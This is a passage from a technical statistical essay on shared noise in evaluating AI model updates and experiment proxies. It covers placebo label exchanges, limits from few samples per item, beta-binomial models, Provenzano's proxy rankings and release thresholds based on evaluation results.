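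The slope avoids this because its denominator is the variance of the base rate, which is the same in both analyses. In the blood-pressure example of Fontanari and Santos, the expected slope of change on baseline is −0.31 whether patients all respond equally or by varying amounts unrelated to their initial pressure. But the expected correlation between the first and second readings falls from 0.69 to 0.59 if the responses have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg.

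A developer should therefore subtract covariances or slopes, and only then convert the result to a correlation. When a true relation exists, noise in the base rate still biases the slope left after subtraction toward zero. Other measures of skill, such as the AUC, also depend on the spread of the target and have no simple equivalent of the covariance to subtract.

### Why exchanging labels adds noise

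Subtraction also requires the placebo to contain the right amount of noise. Exchanging labels within a prompt adds extra noise if the update changed the prompt's true rate, and the amount added depends on the size of that change.

Let the true rates before and after be p₀ and p₁. With equal numbers of samples from each model, a sample picked at random from the pool is a success with probability m = (p₀ + p₁)/2, and its variance is m(1 − m). The average variance of a sample from the two separate models is

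½[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] = m − ½(p₀² + p₁²).

Subtracting this from the pooled variance leaves

½(p₀² + p₁²) − ¼(p₀ + p₁)² = ¼(p₁ − p₀)².

Pooling therefore raises the variance per sample by a quarter of the squared true shift.

| True rates before and after | Average variance per sample | Variance per sample after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
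| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The exchange redistributes a fixed set of samples without replacement, which makes the excess slightly larger. With n samples per model, the variance of the placebo shift exceeds the noise variance of the real shift by an average of (p₁ − p₀)²/(2n − 1).

The excess hardly matters for small shifts. In the running example with true shifts of 10 percentage points, it is about 1% of the noise. But the excess can be very large in a benchmark such as SkillsBench, where skill packages often turn consistent failure into frequent success.

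Zhang and Long used exchanged labels to calculate how many of the 1,531 cells would show a loss or a gain if the packages had no effect. The expected numbers were 367.9 losses, with a central 95% range of 341 to 395, and 365.0 gains. In the real data, 206 cells showed a loss and 598 showed a gain.

Exchanging the labels can produce losses even where a package truly helps, so this result doesn't prove that noise more than accounts for the losses. If a package raises an agent's true success rate from 0.2 to 0.8 and each condition has three trials, the agent will score lower with the package only 1.7% of the time. After the labels are exchanged, the same cell will show a loss about 36% of the time.

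The cells with no successes in the unaided trials add to the excess. In 402 of them the agent had some success with the package, so the observed score rose. The exchange moves some of those successes to the unaided side. In a cell with three pass/fail trials per condition, as most had, this produces a loss with probability 0.2 if there were two successes and 0.5 if there were one or three. These 402 cells would contribute about 80 to 200 of the 367.9 expected losses.

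Zhang and Long point out that strongly beneficial packages inflate the expected number of losses, and that many helpful packages and a few harmful ones could together still produce fewer losses than expected. The exchange is valid for testing whether any package has any effect, but it does not estimate how many losses noise would produce when many packages help and none do harm. That number depends on how the true rates with and without the package are distributed across cells, and three trials per condition are too few to determine this distribution.

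### What a few samples per item can reveal

With n samples per prompt, the data consist of the share of prompts with no successes, one success, and so on up to n. The expected share with k successes is the average over prompts of

C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples. Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than pⁿ. The data therefore depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, which are the first n moments of the distribution of true rates. If two distributions agree on those moments, no number of prompts will tell them apart.

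All four distributions in the table have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the running example, and the same third moment. With three samples per prompt, each produces no successes on 18.5% of prompts, one on 31.5%, two on 31.5%, and three on 18.5%.

| Distribution of true rates | Prompts with a true rate of at least 0.9 | Success on a fourth sample, after three successes |
|---|---|---|
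| Half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | 0% | 67% |
| 12.5% at 0.1, 75% at 0.5, 12.5% at 0.9 | 12.5% | 70% |
| 8% at 0, 84% at 0.5, 8% at 1 | 8% | 72% |
| Bell-shaped (beta distribution) | 1.3% | 68% |

With three samples per prompt, the developer cannot tell whether a true rate of 0.9 is common or never occurs. The same limit applies to any rule with a cutoff on the true rate, to a ranking of prompts by true rate, and to the accuracy of a classifier that predicts which prompts have truly changed.

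The last column shows that the limit is sometimes mild. How far prompts with three successes will fall back depends on the fourth moment, which cannot be estimated from three samples. But the first three moments put the answer between 67% and 72%, which may be narrow enough for the developer's purpose.

This is also why a held-out test needs a sample that the rule didn't use. A rule that uses two samples to choose prompts can be tested on a third, but a rule that uses all three needs a fourth. Zhang and Long set aside one trial per condition, so they tested rules that use at most two trials, not the three-trial rules used in replay.

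*Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (Ye and Bickel, 2021) traces the moment limit to Henry Teicher's work of 1963. Teicher also proved that if the true rates take only K different values, 2K − 1 samples per item are enough to identify the distribution, and fewer are not. Three samples are therefore enough when K is 2. A developer who was sure that there were only two true rates could conclude that they were 0.3 and 0.7, but the data could not confirm that there were only two.

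Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show how to estimate the moments that are identifiable from the data. If an item has X successes in n samples, C(X, k)/C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate of pᵏ, because it is the share of groups of k samples in which every sample succeeded. For example, if an item has two successes in three samples, the estimate of p² is 1/3.

They also prove a lower limit on the error in the estimated distribution, measured as the average distance the true rates would have to move to match it. For any method, there is some distribution on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4n), where n is the number of samples per item, however many items there are. This limit is about 8 percentage points with three samples and 2.5 with ten.

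More sophisticated estimation does not remove the limit. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that, with few samples per item, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best possible rate, compared with 1/√n when the observed rates are used directly. But many different distributions can have the same maximum likelihood, and the data give no basis for choosing among them.

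### Items measured before and after a change

For an update or a skill package, each item has two true rates, and the developer needs their joint distribution. Researchers who study hiring face an equivalent problem when they send fictitious applications with distinctively white or Black names to the same employers. Each job has a true callback rate for each group, and the researchers want to know for which jobs the two rates differ.

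In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) show that m applications from one group and n from the other make it possible to estimate the average of p₁ʲp₂ᵏ for every j up to m and every k up to n. Two applications per group are enough to estimate how much the gaps vary across jobs. But no fixed number of applications determines the share of jobs with any gap, since a gap can be arbitrarily small. They instead calculate the lowest and highest shares consistent with the data.

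If a job with two white and two Black applicants treats the groups equally and calls back two people, the probability that both are white is 1/6. This outcome is therefore weak evidence of discrimination on its own, but data from other jobs make it stronger. Kline and Walters estimate that at least 85% of jobs with this outcome discriminate in one experiment, and at least 73% in another.

The same reasoning applies to a prompt on which a behaviour appears in neither of two samples from the base model but in both of two samples from the updated model. The probability that the update truly changed the model's behaviour on this prompt depends on how many other prompts it affected.

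Identifying individual items remains difficult even with more samples. Under a simplified model of the first experiment, Kline and Walters calculate that an investigator sending ten applications per job could detect only 7 to 10% of discriminating jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the non-discriminating ones.

### Li and Ni's check for changing noise

Signal-dependent noise also affects confidence intervals for the reliability. Li and Ni's proposed rule for deciding when to apply Spearman's correction divides by an upper confidence bound for each reliability, and the standard bound assumes that every item has the same noise variance. To check this assumption, they calculate each item's mean and variance over repeated measurements, then take the Spearman correlation S between the two across items. If S is above 0.5 or below −0.5, they also calculate a bound by resampling items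 400 times, and use the larger of the two.

Li and Ni tested the bounds in simulations where each bound should be at or above the true reliability 90% of the time. The standard bound did so 88 to 90% of the time for S up to about 0.5. With S near 0.74, the rate was 81 to 84% in one set of simulations and 79% in another, where resampling raised it to 87%. They included 0.74 because one of their real measures, the early training error on the image dataset CIFAR-10, had an S that high. The two measures from CIFAR-100 had S values of 0.15 and −0.38.

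These failures are modest and affect only the bound. The corrected correlation requires noise that averages to zero for every item, but the noise need not be equal in size. Li and Ni also note that they calculated S from the true values in their simulations, whereas in practice researchers have only noisy means. Noise weakens S, so the check will miss some cases when the measures are unreliable.

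The check has a more basic weakness for pass rates because it tests for noise that steadily rises or falls with the score, whereas the noise in a pass rate rises and then falls. In the running example, the rates are symmetrical around 0.5, so S is about zero and the check would not flag a problem. If every observed rate were at most 0.5, S would be 1. The variance over an item's pass/fail samples is a fixed function of its observed rate, so S depends only on where the observed rates lie. Li and Ni designed the check for continuous scores whose noise has an unknown form. The form is known for pass rates, so the developer can skip the check and use a method that allows for it.

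### Transforming the rates

One such method is to change the scale so that the noise has the same variance everywhere. For pass rates, the usual choice is the arcsine of the square root of the rate, arcsin √p̂. Its slope at p is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), so a small error in the rate has a variance on the new scale of about

[1/(4p(1 − p))] × [p(1 − p)/n] = 1/(4n),

which does not depend on p.

With ten samples, this works fairly well except near 0 and 1. The predicted variance is 0.025, and the actual variance is 0.029 at a true rate of 0.5 and 0.032 at 0.05, but only 0.009 at 0.01. With three samples it works badly: the predicted variance is 0.083 at every true rate, but the actual variance is 0.176 at 0.5 and 0.050 at 0.05.

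The transform can therefore remove much of the false skill in predicting absolute shifts if there are at least about ten samples and few extreme rates. It doesn't remove shared noise, because the predictor and the shift are still both computed using the base samples.

The transformation also makes the correction for shared noise inexact. At a true rate of 0.05, the transformed value should be 0.23, but with ten samples it averages only 0.14. At 0.5 the average is correct. The noise on the new scale therefore doesn't average to zero for every prompt, so subtracting the noise covariance no longer removes all the bias.

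The new scale also changes the question, because a rise from 1% to 5% counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 62%. That may suit a developer who is worried about rare behaviours, but not one who wants to forecast an average score.

### Assuming a shape for the true rates

The other common remedy is a beta-binomial model. It treats each item's successes as binomial and assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, so its first two moments determine it, and two samples per item are enough to fit it. The developer can then simulate placebo data with realistic noise at every true rate, or calculate the expected result of any rule with a cutoff.

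Some evidence suggests that the assumption is reasonable for language models. Wang found that beta distributions closely matched the spread of pass rates across questions on MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified. More accurate models tended to have more questions with pass rates near 0 and 1, whereas very weak models had a single peak. However, Wang combined the answers of models with similar overall accuracy, and a good fit to these averages does not guarantee a good fit to any one model.

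Li and Ni used the beta-binomial model to check a standard estimate of reliability that does not account for scores being pass/fail. They had 15 language models answer 2,365 science questions under 32 prompt formats. The two methods agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of the language models, but differed by 0.12 for Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy dropped sharply in the formats that included two solved examples, but the beta-binomial model assumes that all formats are interchangeable.

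Agreement about reliability is little evidence that the model accurately estimates how many prompts exceed a cutoff, because reliability depends only on the first two moments, which can be estimated without the model. For the four distributions in the table, a beta-binomial model fitted to three samples per prompt would estimate that 1.3% of prompts have a true rate of at least 0.9, whether the correct figure was 0%, 8% or 12.5%. After three successes, it would predict a 68% chance of success on a fourth sample, which would be off by at most about 4 percentage points.

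Kline and Walters's study illustrates how much an assumed shape can matter. Without assuming a form for the callback rates, they estimated that at least 85% of the jobs that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. The estimate was 62% under a model that assumed a particular form and was fitted to the same experiment. Both estimates have sampling error, but 62% is well below the minimum that the data alone seemed to allow.

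Drawing more samples on some of the prompts can test the assumption. With ten samples per prompt, the expected share of prompts on which all ten agree is 5.3% under the beta distribution in the table, 2.8% under the distribution with rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and 8.9% under the one with rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Ten samples on each of a thousand prompts would be enough to distinguish the three distributions, but three samples per prompt would not be, even with a million prompts.

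## Choosing among predictors when shared noise is informative

Subtracting the noise covariance gives a less biased estimate of how well a predictor works. But a developer choosing among several predictors only needs to rank them correctly, and less biased estimates can produce a worse ranking. Provenzano makes this argument about online experiments, where a company has to choose a proxy for a slow outcome such as long-term profit. The proxy's measured effect is the predictor, and the effect on the slow outcome is the target.

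### Why an exact correction can rank worse

Provenzano's example has two proxies, A and B. A is better because its true effects have the higher covariance with the target.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance with the target | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Noise covariance | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A ranks first on both the observed and the corrected covariances. But the company estimates the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments, so they contain considerable chance error. The noise covariances come from millions of individual customers and are almost exact. Subtracting them shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the chance error unchanged. To order the proxies as reliably as before, the company would need a standard error one quarter as large, which takes sixteen times as many experiments.

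If the measured gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the company would put A first about 98% of the time without the correction, but only 69% of the time with it.

The example depends on A having the larger noise covariance. If the two noise covariances were swapped, the observed covariances would be 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B. The uncorrected ranking would then be wrong, and more experiments would only make the company more confident in it.

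### Three premises

Keeping the shared noise helps only under certain conditions:

1. The noise covariance reflects a stable relation between the proxy and the target.
2. Proxies with more strongly correlated noise also tend to agree better with the target in their true effects.
3. The experiments are few and the target is noisy.

Provenzano tested these premises on the archive of 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies described earlier. The target was the effect on profit during each experiment and the four weeks after it.

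The noise in any one experiment is random, but its covariance depends on how the two metrics vary together across customers, and that relationship changes little. Over 200 random splits of the data into halves, the median correlation between the proxies' noise covariances in the two halves was 0.9987.

Testing whether this relation tracks true agreement requires a measure of agreement without shared noise. Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two halves, measured the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on profit in the other, and correlated the two effects across experiments with Spearman's correction. Across the proxies, this cross-half agreement had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the noise correlation (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80). If both measures were normally distributed, they would put about 73% of pairs of proxies in the same order.

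This evidence is weaker because 55 of the 69 proxies are averages of the same 14 basic metrics. Among those 14, the rank correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. For all 69 proxies, the rank correlation was only 0.34 when Provenzano compared covariances instead of correlations.

The target was certainly noisy. The measured effects on profit had an estimated reliability of 0.104, with an interval that included zero. The archive was also smaller than it looked, because a few experiments with unusually large effects dominated the results. Provenzano calculated an effective number of experiments for each proxy,

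(Σd²)²/Σd⁴,

where d is the difference between one experiment's effect on the proxy and the average effect. If all 262 differences were equally large, the effective number would be 262. If two were ten times as large as the other 260, it would be about 10. The median for the real proxies was 10.0.

### How many experiments would be enough?

Provenzano derives the number of experiments at which an exact correction starts to help. Scale the true covariances so that their variance across proxies is 1. Let w be the standard deviation of the noise covariances on that scale, and r their correlation with the true covariances. Estimating the covariances from K experiments adds chance error with variance c²/K. The correlation of each score with the truth is then

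uncorrected: (1 + wr)/√(1 + w² + 2wr + c²/K)

corrected: 1/√(1 + c²/K).

For normally distributed scores, a higher correlation with the truth means a higher probability of ordering two proxies correctly. Setting the two correlations equal and solving for K gives

K* = c²r(2 + wr)/[w(1 − r²)].

When r is positive, exact subtraction improves the ranking only if there are more than K* experiments, and makes it worse if there are fewer. K* rises with r, so the more informative the shared noise is, the more experiments are needed for the correction to help.

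The formula is inconclusive for this archive because the actual number of experiments, 262, lies between two estimates of K*. With w set to 1, K* is about 605 using the rank correlation of 0.69 for all 69 proxies, and about 151 using the 0.34 found with covariances.

### Simulated rankings

Provenzano therefore simulated archives with noise and effects like those of the real one, but with a known correct ranking. Provenzano gave every method the exact noise covariances, so none lost accuracy by estimating them badly. The table gives pair accuracy, the probability that a method orders two randomly chosen proxies correctly. Deming and York regressions fit a line while allowing for noise in both variables, but only York regression accounts for noise that the variables share.

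| Method | Treatment of shared noise | 262 experiments | Unlimited experiments | 262 experiments, no shared noise in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deming regression | Kept | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.807 |
| Plain correlation | Kept | 0.817 | 0.909 | 0.602 |
| York regression | Partly removed | 0.788 | 0.930 | 0.807 |
| Corrected slope | Removed | 0.730 | 0.935 | 0.715 |
| Corrected covariance, divided by the spread of the proxy's true effects | Removed | 0.643 | 1.000 | 0.632 |

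With unlimited experiments, the method in the last row ranks perfectly, but with 262 it is the worst in the table. The plain correlation got its advantage from the shared noise. When Provenzano simulated data without that noise, the plain correlation's accuracy fell to 0.602, lower than that of any other method (last column).

Deming regression did best over the whole ranking, so correcting for the proxy's own noise can help. But someone choosing a single proxy cares mainly about the top of the list. The plain correlation recovered 67% of the true top five, compared with 52% for Deming regression and 21% for the method in the last row.

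Another method uses a random-effects model to estimate the correlation of true effects. With 262 experiments, its average error was only +0.006, compared with −0.19 for the plain correlation, but its pair accuracy was lower, at 0.72 against 0.82. Chance errors that differ from proxy to proxy change the order of the proxies, but a bias that affects them all equally does not.

### Choosing a predictor and judging it

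In the test on real experiments mentioned earlier, each method ranked the proxies on half of the archive. On the other half, Provenzano calculated, for each proxy, the average effect on profit if the company launched a change whenever that proxy rose significantly, using different customers to decide on the launch and to measure the profit. Provenzano judged each method by the rank correlation between its scores for the proxies and these average effects.

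The plain correlation scored 0.249, and the methods that removed some or all of the shared noise scored 0.12 to 0.21. The noise correlation alone, which uses no measured effects, scored 0.305. No method's score differed statistically significantly from the plain correlation's, but the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulation.

Using the same customers for both the decision and the payoff inflated the plain correlation's reward to 0.562, more than double its value with separate customers. This is strong evidence for removing shared noise when judging skill, even if a developer keeps it when choosing among predictors. The top-ranked proxy also may not be any good, since shared noise would put some proxy first even if none were truly related to the target.

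The argument against correction should also apply to using separate samples, although Provenzano did not test them as a way to rank proxies. Separate samples remove the shared noise, as subtraction does, and their smaller size adds more chance error.

### When shared noise points the wrong way

In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), Bibaut, Chou and colleagues at Netflix argue for removing the shared noise. They give the clickbait example described earlier, in which the noise in clicks and purchases is positively correlated but the true effects are negatively correlated. Keeping the shared noise would move any such candidate metric up the ranking when it belongs at the bottom.

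Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, show how this affects decisions. Suppose a company launches every change that raises the proxy. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, the average gain is proportional to

Cov(X, Y)/SD(X + e),

where X and Y are the true effects on the proxy and the outcome, and e is the noise in the proxy's measured effect. If the company measures the gain on the same customers, the numerator becomes Cov(X, Y) + Cov(e, u), where u is the noise in the outcome. In their simulations, this made a bad proxy with strongly correlated noise look better than a good one, and running more experiments of the same size did not help.

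Chou and colleagues also compared launch rules on 123 past Netflix experiments. One rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain on a new proxy. A looser rule also accepted versions whose gain was significant only on the old proxy. The looser rule looked far better when data from the same customers was used to choose and score the versions, but the two rules looked about equal when the data came from different customers. They think shared noise was probably part of the reason, along with the looser rule's higher rate of false positives.

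The other Netflix evidence concerns estimates rather than rankings. Bibaut and colleagues examined effects on a short-term and a long-term metric in 96 comparisons. The slope relating the two effects was about 50% steeper with a million users per experiment than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise covariance reduced the median error of the estimated covariance by about 63%, although they measured error against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments.

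It is unclear how common the clickbait pattern is. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, but they named changes to content quality as an exception. When Facebook removed measures of quality from its ranking for some users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. This evidence is indirect because it does not compare the effects with correlations across users.

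The workshop's participants also agreed that good decisions and unbiased estimates are different goals. But aiming for good decisions does not necessarily mean keeping shared noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines a proxy with the outcome itself so as to maximise the gains from launch decisions. The best weights are approximately proportional to

[S + (1 + z²)N]⁻¹g,

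where S is the covariance matrix of the true effects, N is that of the noise, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. The vector g contains each metric's true covariance with the outcome. The noise covariance affects how far to trust each metric, but it does not count as evidence that a proxy is good. With the settings in Chou's simulations, the proxy's weight falls from 93% with 1,000 users per group to 21% with 10,000.

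This formula requires an estimate of g from past experiments, and a small archive gives a poor one. Provenzano found that the target in Bibaut and colleagues' simulations had a reliability of at least 0.976, compared with 0.104 in the real archive, so the two sides tested their methods under very different conditions. Provenzano's rank correlation of 0.65 is also an average tendency, and individual proxies could still behave like clickbait.

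### Finding out which case applies

Provenzano recommends three checks before choosing a method:

1. Calculate the effective number of experiments.
2. Measure whether the noise correlation tracks cross-half agreement.
3. Rank the proxies on some experiments and score them on others, with different customers for each decision and its payoff.

With tens of effective experiments, Provenzano advises ranking proxies by an uncorrected or mildly corrected slope if the noise correlation strongly tracks agreement, and by a mildly corrected slope if it does not. With hundreds, Provenzano recommends correcting in either case. The advice does not cover a noise correlation that falls strongly as agreement rises, but keeping the shared noise would then tend to rank the worst proxies first.

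These thresholds depend on how reliably the company can measure the target. In the main simulations, the corrected slope never beat the plain correlation at a reliability of 0.104, even with 1,000 experiments. It beat it with 262 experiments at a reliability of 0.60, and with 50 at 0.951.

All the real data come from one company and one target, and Provenzano set up the simulations to match that archive. The choice of candidates may also have favoured the plain correlation, because Provenzano had chosen 20 of the 69 candidate proxies partly for their high uncorrected correlations. Without those 20, the plain correlation's reward fell from 0.249 to 0.191, though the two most aggressive corrections still had rewards below 0.07. When Provenzano ranked the proxies on the smaller of two product areas and tested them on the larger, the plain correlation did better than the noise correlation alone.

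### Releasing an AI system on evaluation results alone

Some decisions about AI systems need more than a ranking. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when a team can release a change based on its evaluation results, without first running an A/B test on users. The team needs to know how likely a change with a given evaluation gain is to have no benefit or do harm. It has to learn this from past changes for which it measured both the evaluation gain and the effect on users.

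Noise in the past data hides the relation between evaluation gains and user effects, so the team needs to remove it. The new change's evaluation gain is also noisy, and the team has to allow for this when it sets a threshold for release. A more precise evaluation would reduce this second source of uncertainty, but data on more past changes would not.

Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support agent with 200 past changes. True evaluation gains explain 60% of the variance in true user effects, but noise would reduce the observed figure to 24%. With a 10% limit on the risk, the team could release changes with an evaluation gain of at least 2.94 percentage points and drop those with a loss of at least 3.02 points. The other 80% or so would still need an A/B test.

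These figures assume that the errors in the evaluation and the A/B test are independent. They may not be if the team evaluates the same user sessions that supply the A/B test's results. In the example, the true covariance is about 0.465, and the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 0.3 percentage points. An error correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the covariance. If the team corrects only the variances, the apparent share of variance explained becomes

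(0.465 + 0.09)²/(4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.86,

instead of 0.60. The calculated threshold for release then falls from 2.94 to about 2.0 points. A change that only just passed would have about a 19% chance of no benefit or harm, not the intended 10%.

In Schultzberg's simulations, the share of released changes that did not help rose from 5.2% with independent errors to 9.6% with an error correlation of 0.3 and 11.6% with a correlation of 0.5. A release threshold depends on the size of the relation between the predictor and the evaluation result, so shared noise matters when setting one even if it leaves a ranking of evaluations unchanged.

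Removing noise may also show that an evaluation is not useful for the decision. Schultzberg had a language model rate how clearly headlines told readers what they would get, then compared the ratings with click rates in 183 past experiments. Both measures of change were fairly reliable (0.93 and 0.74), but rating gains explained only about 2% of the variance in true effects on clicks. The calculated threshold for skipping an A/B test was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would have needed a test.

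### Choosing among predictors of AI evaluation results

None of these sources tests whether shared noise helps rank predictors of AI evaluation results. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they change a model or its instructions. The situation most like Provenzano's would be a team choosing among several automatic scores, all computed from the same conversations as the user outcome. If the team had records of enough past updates, it could split the conversations within each update and run Provenzano's checks.

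The argument is harder to apply to the running example, because the predictors do not all share samples with the target. The base rate's noise covariance with the shift is always −Var(e) because the shift is computed by subtracting the baseline, whether or not the base rate predicts true changes. A predictor that uses no base samples, such as a larger model's pass rate, has a noise covariance of zero. Keeping the shared noise would therefore favour predictors that reuse the baseline.

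In the earlier case, where true shifts were unrelated to the base rate, the base rate still had an observed correlation of −0.38 with the shift. A noise-free predictor from another source, with a correlation of 0.5 with the true shift, would have an observed correlation of only about 0.22. A developer who chose the predictor with the strongest observed correlation would usually pick the base rate, and testing more prompts would make this mistake more likely.
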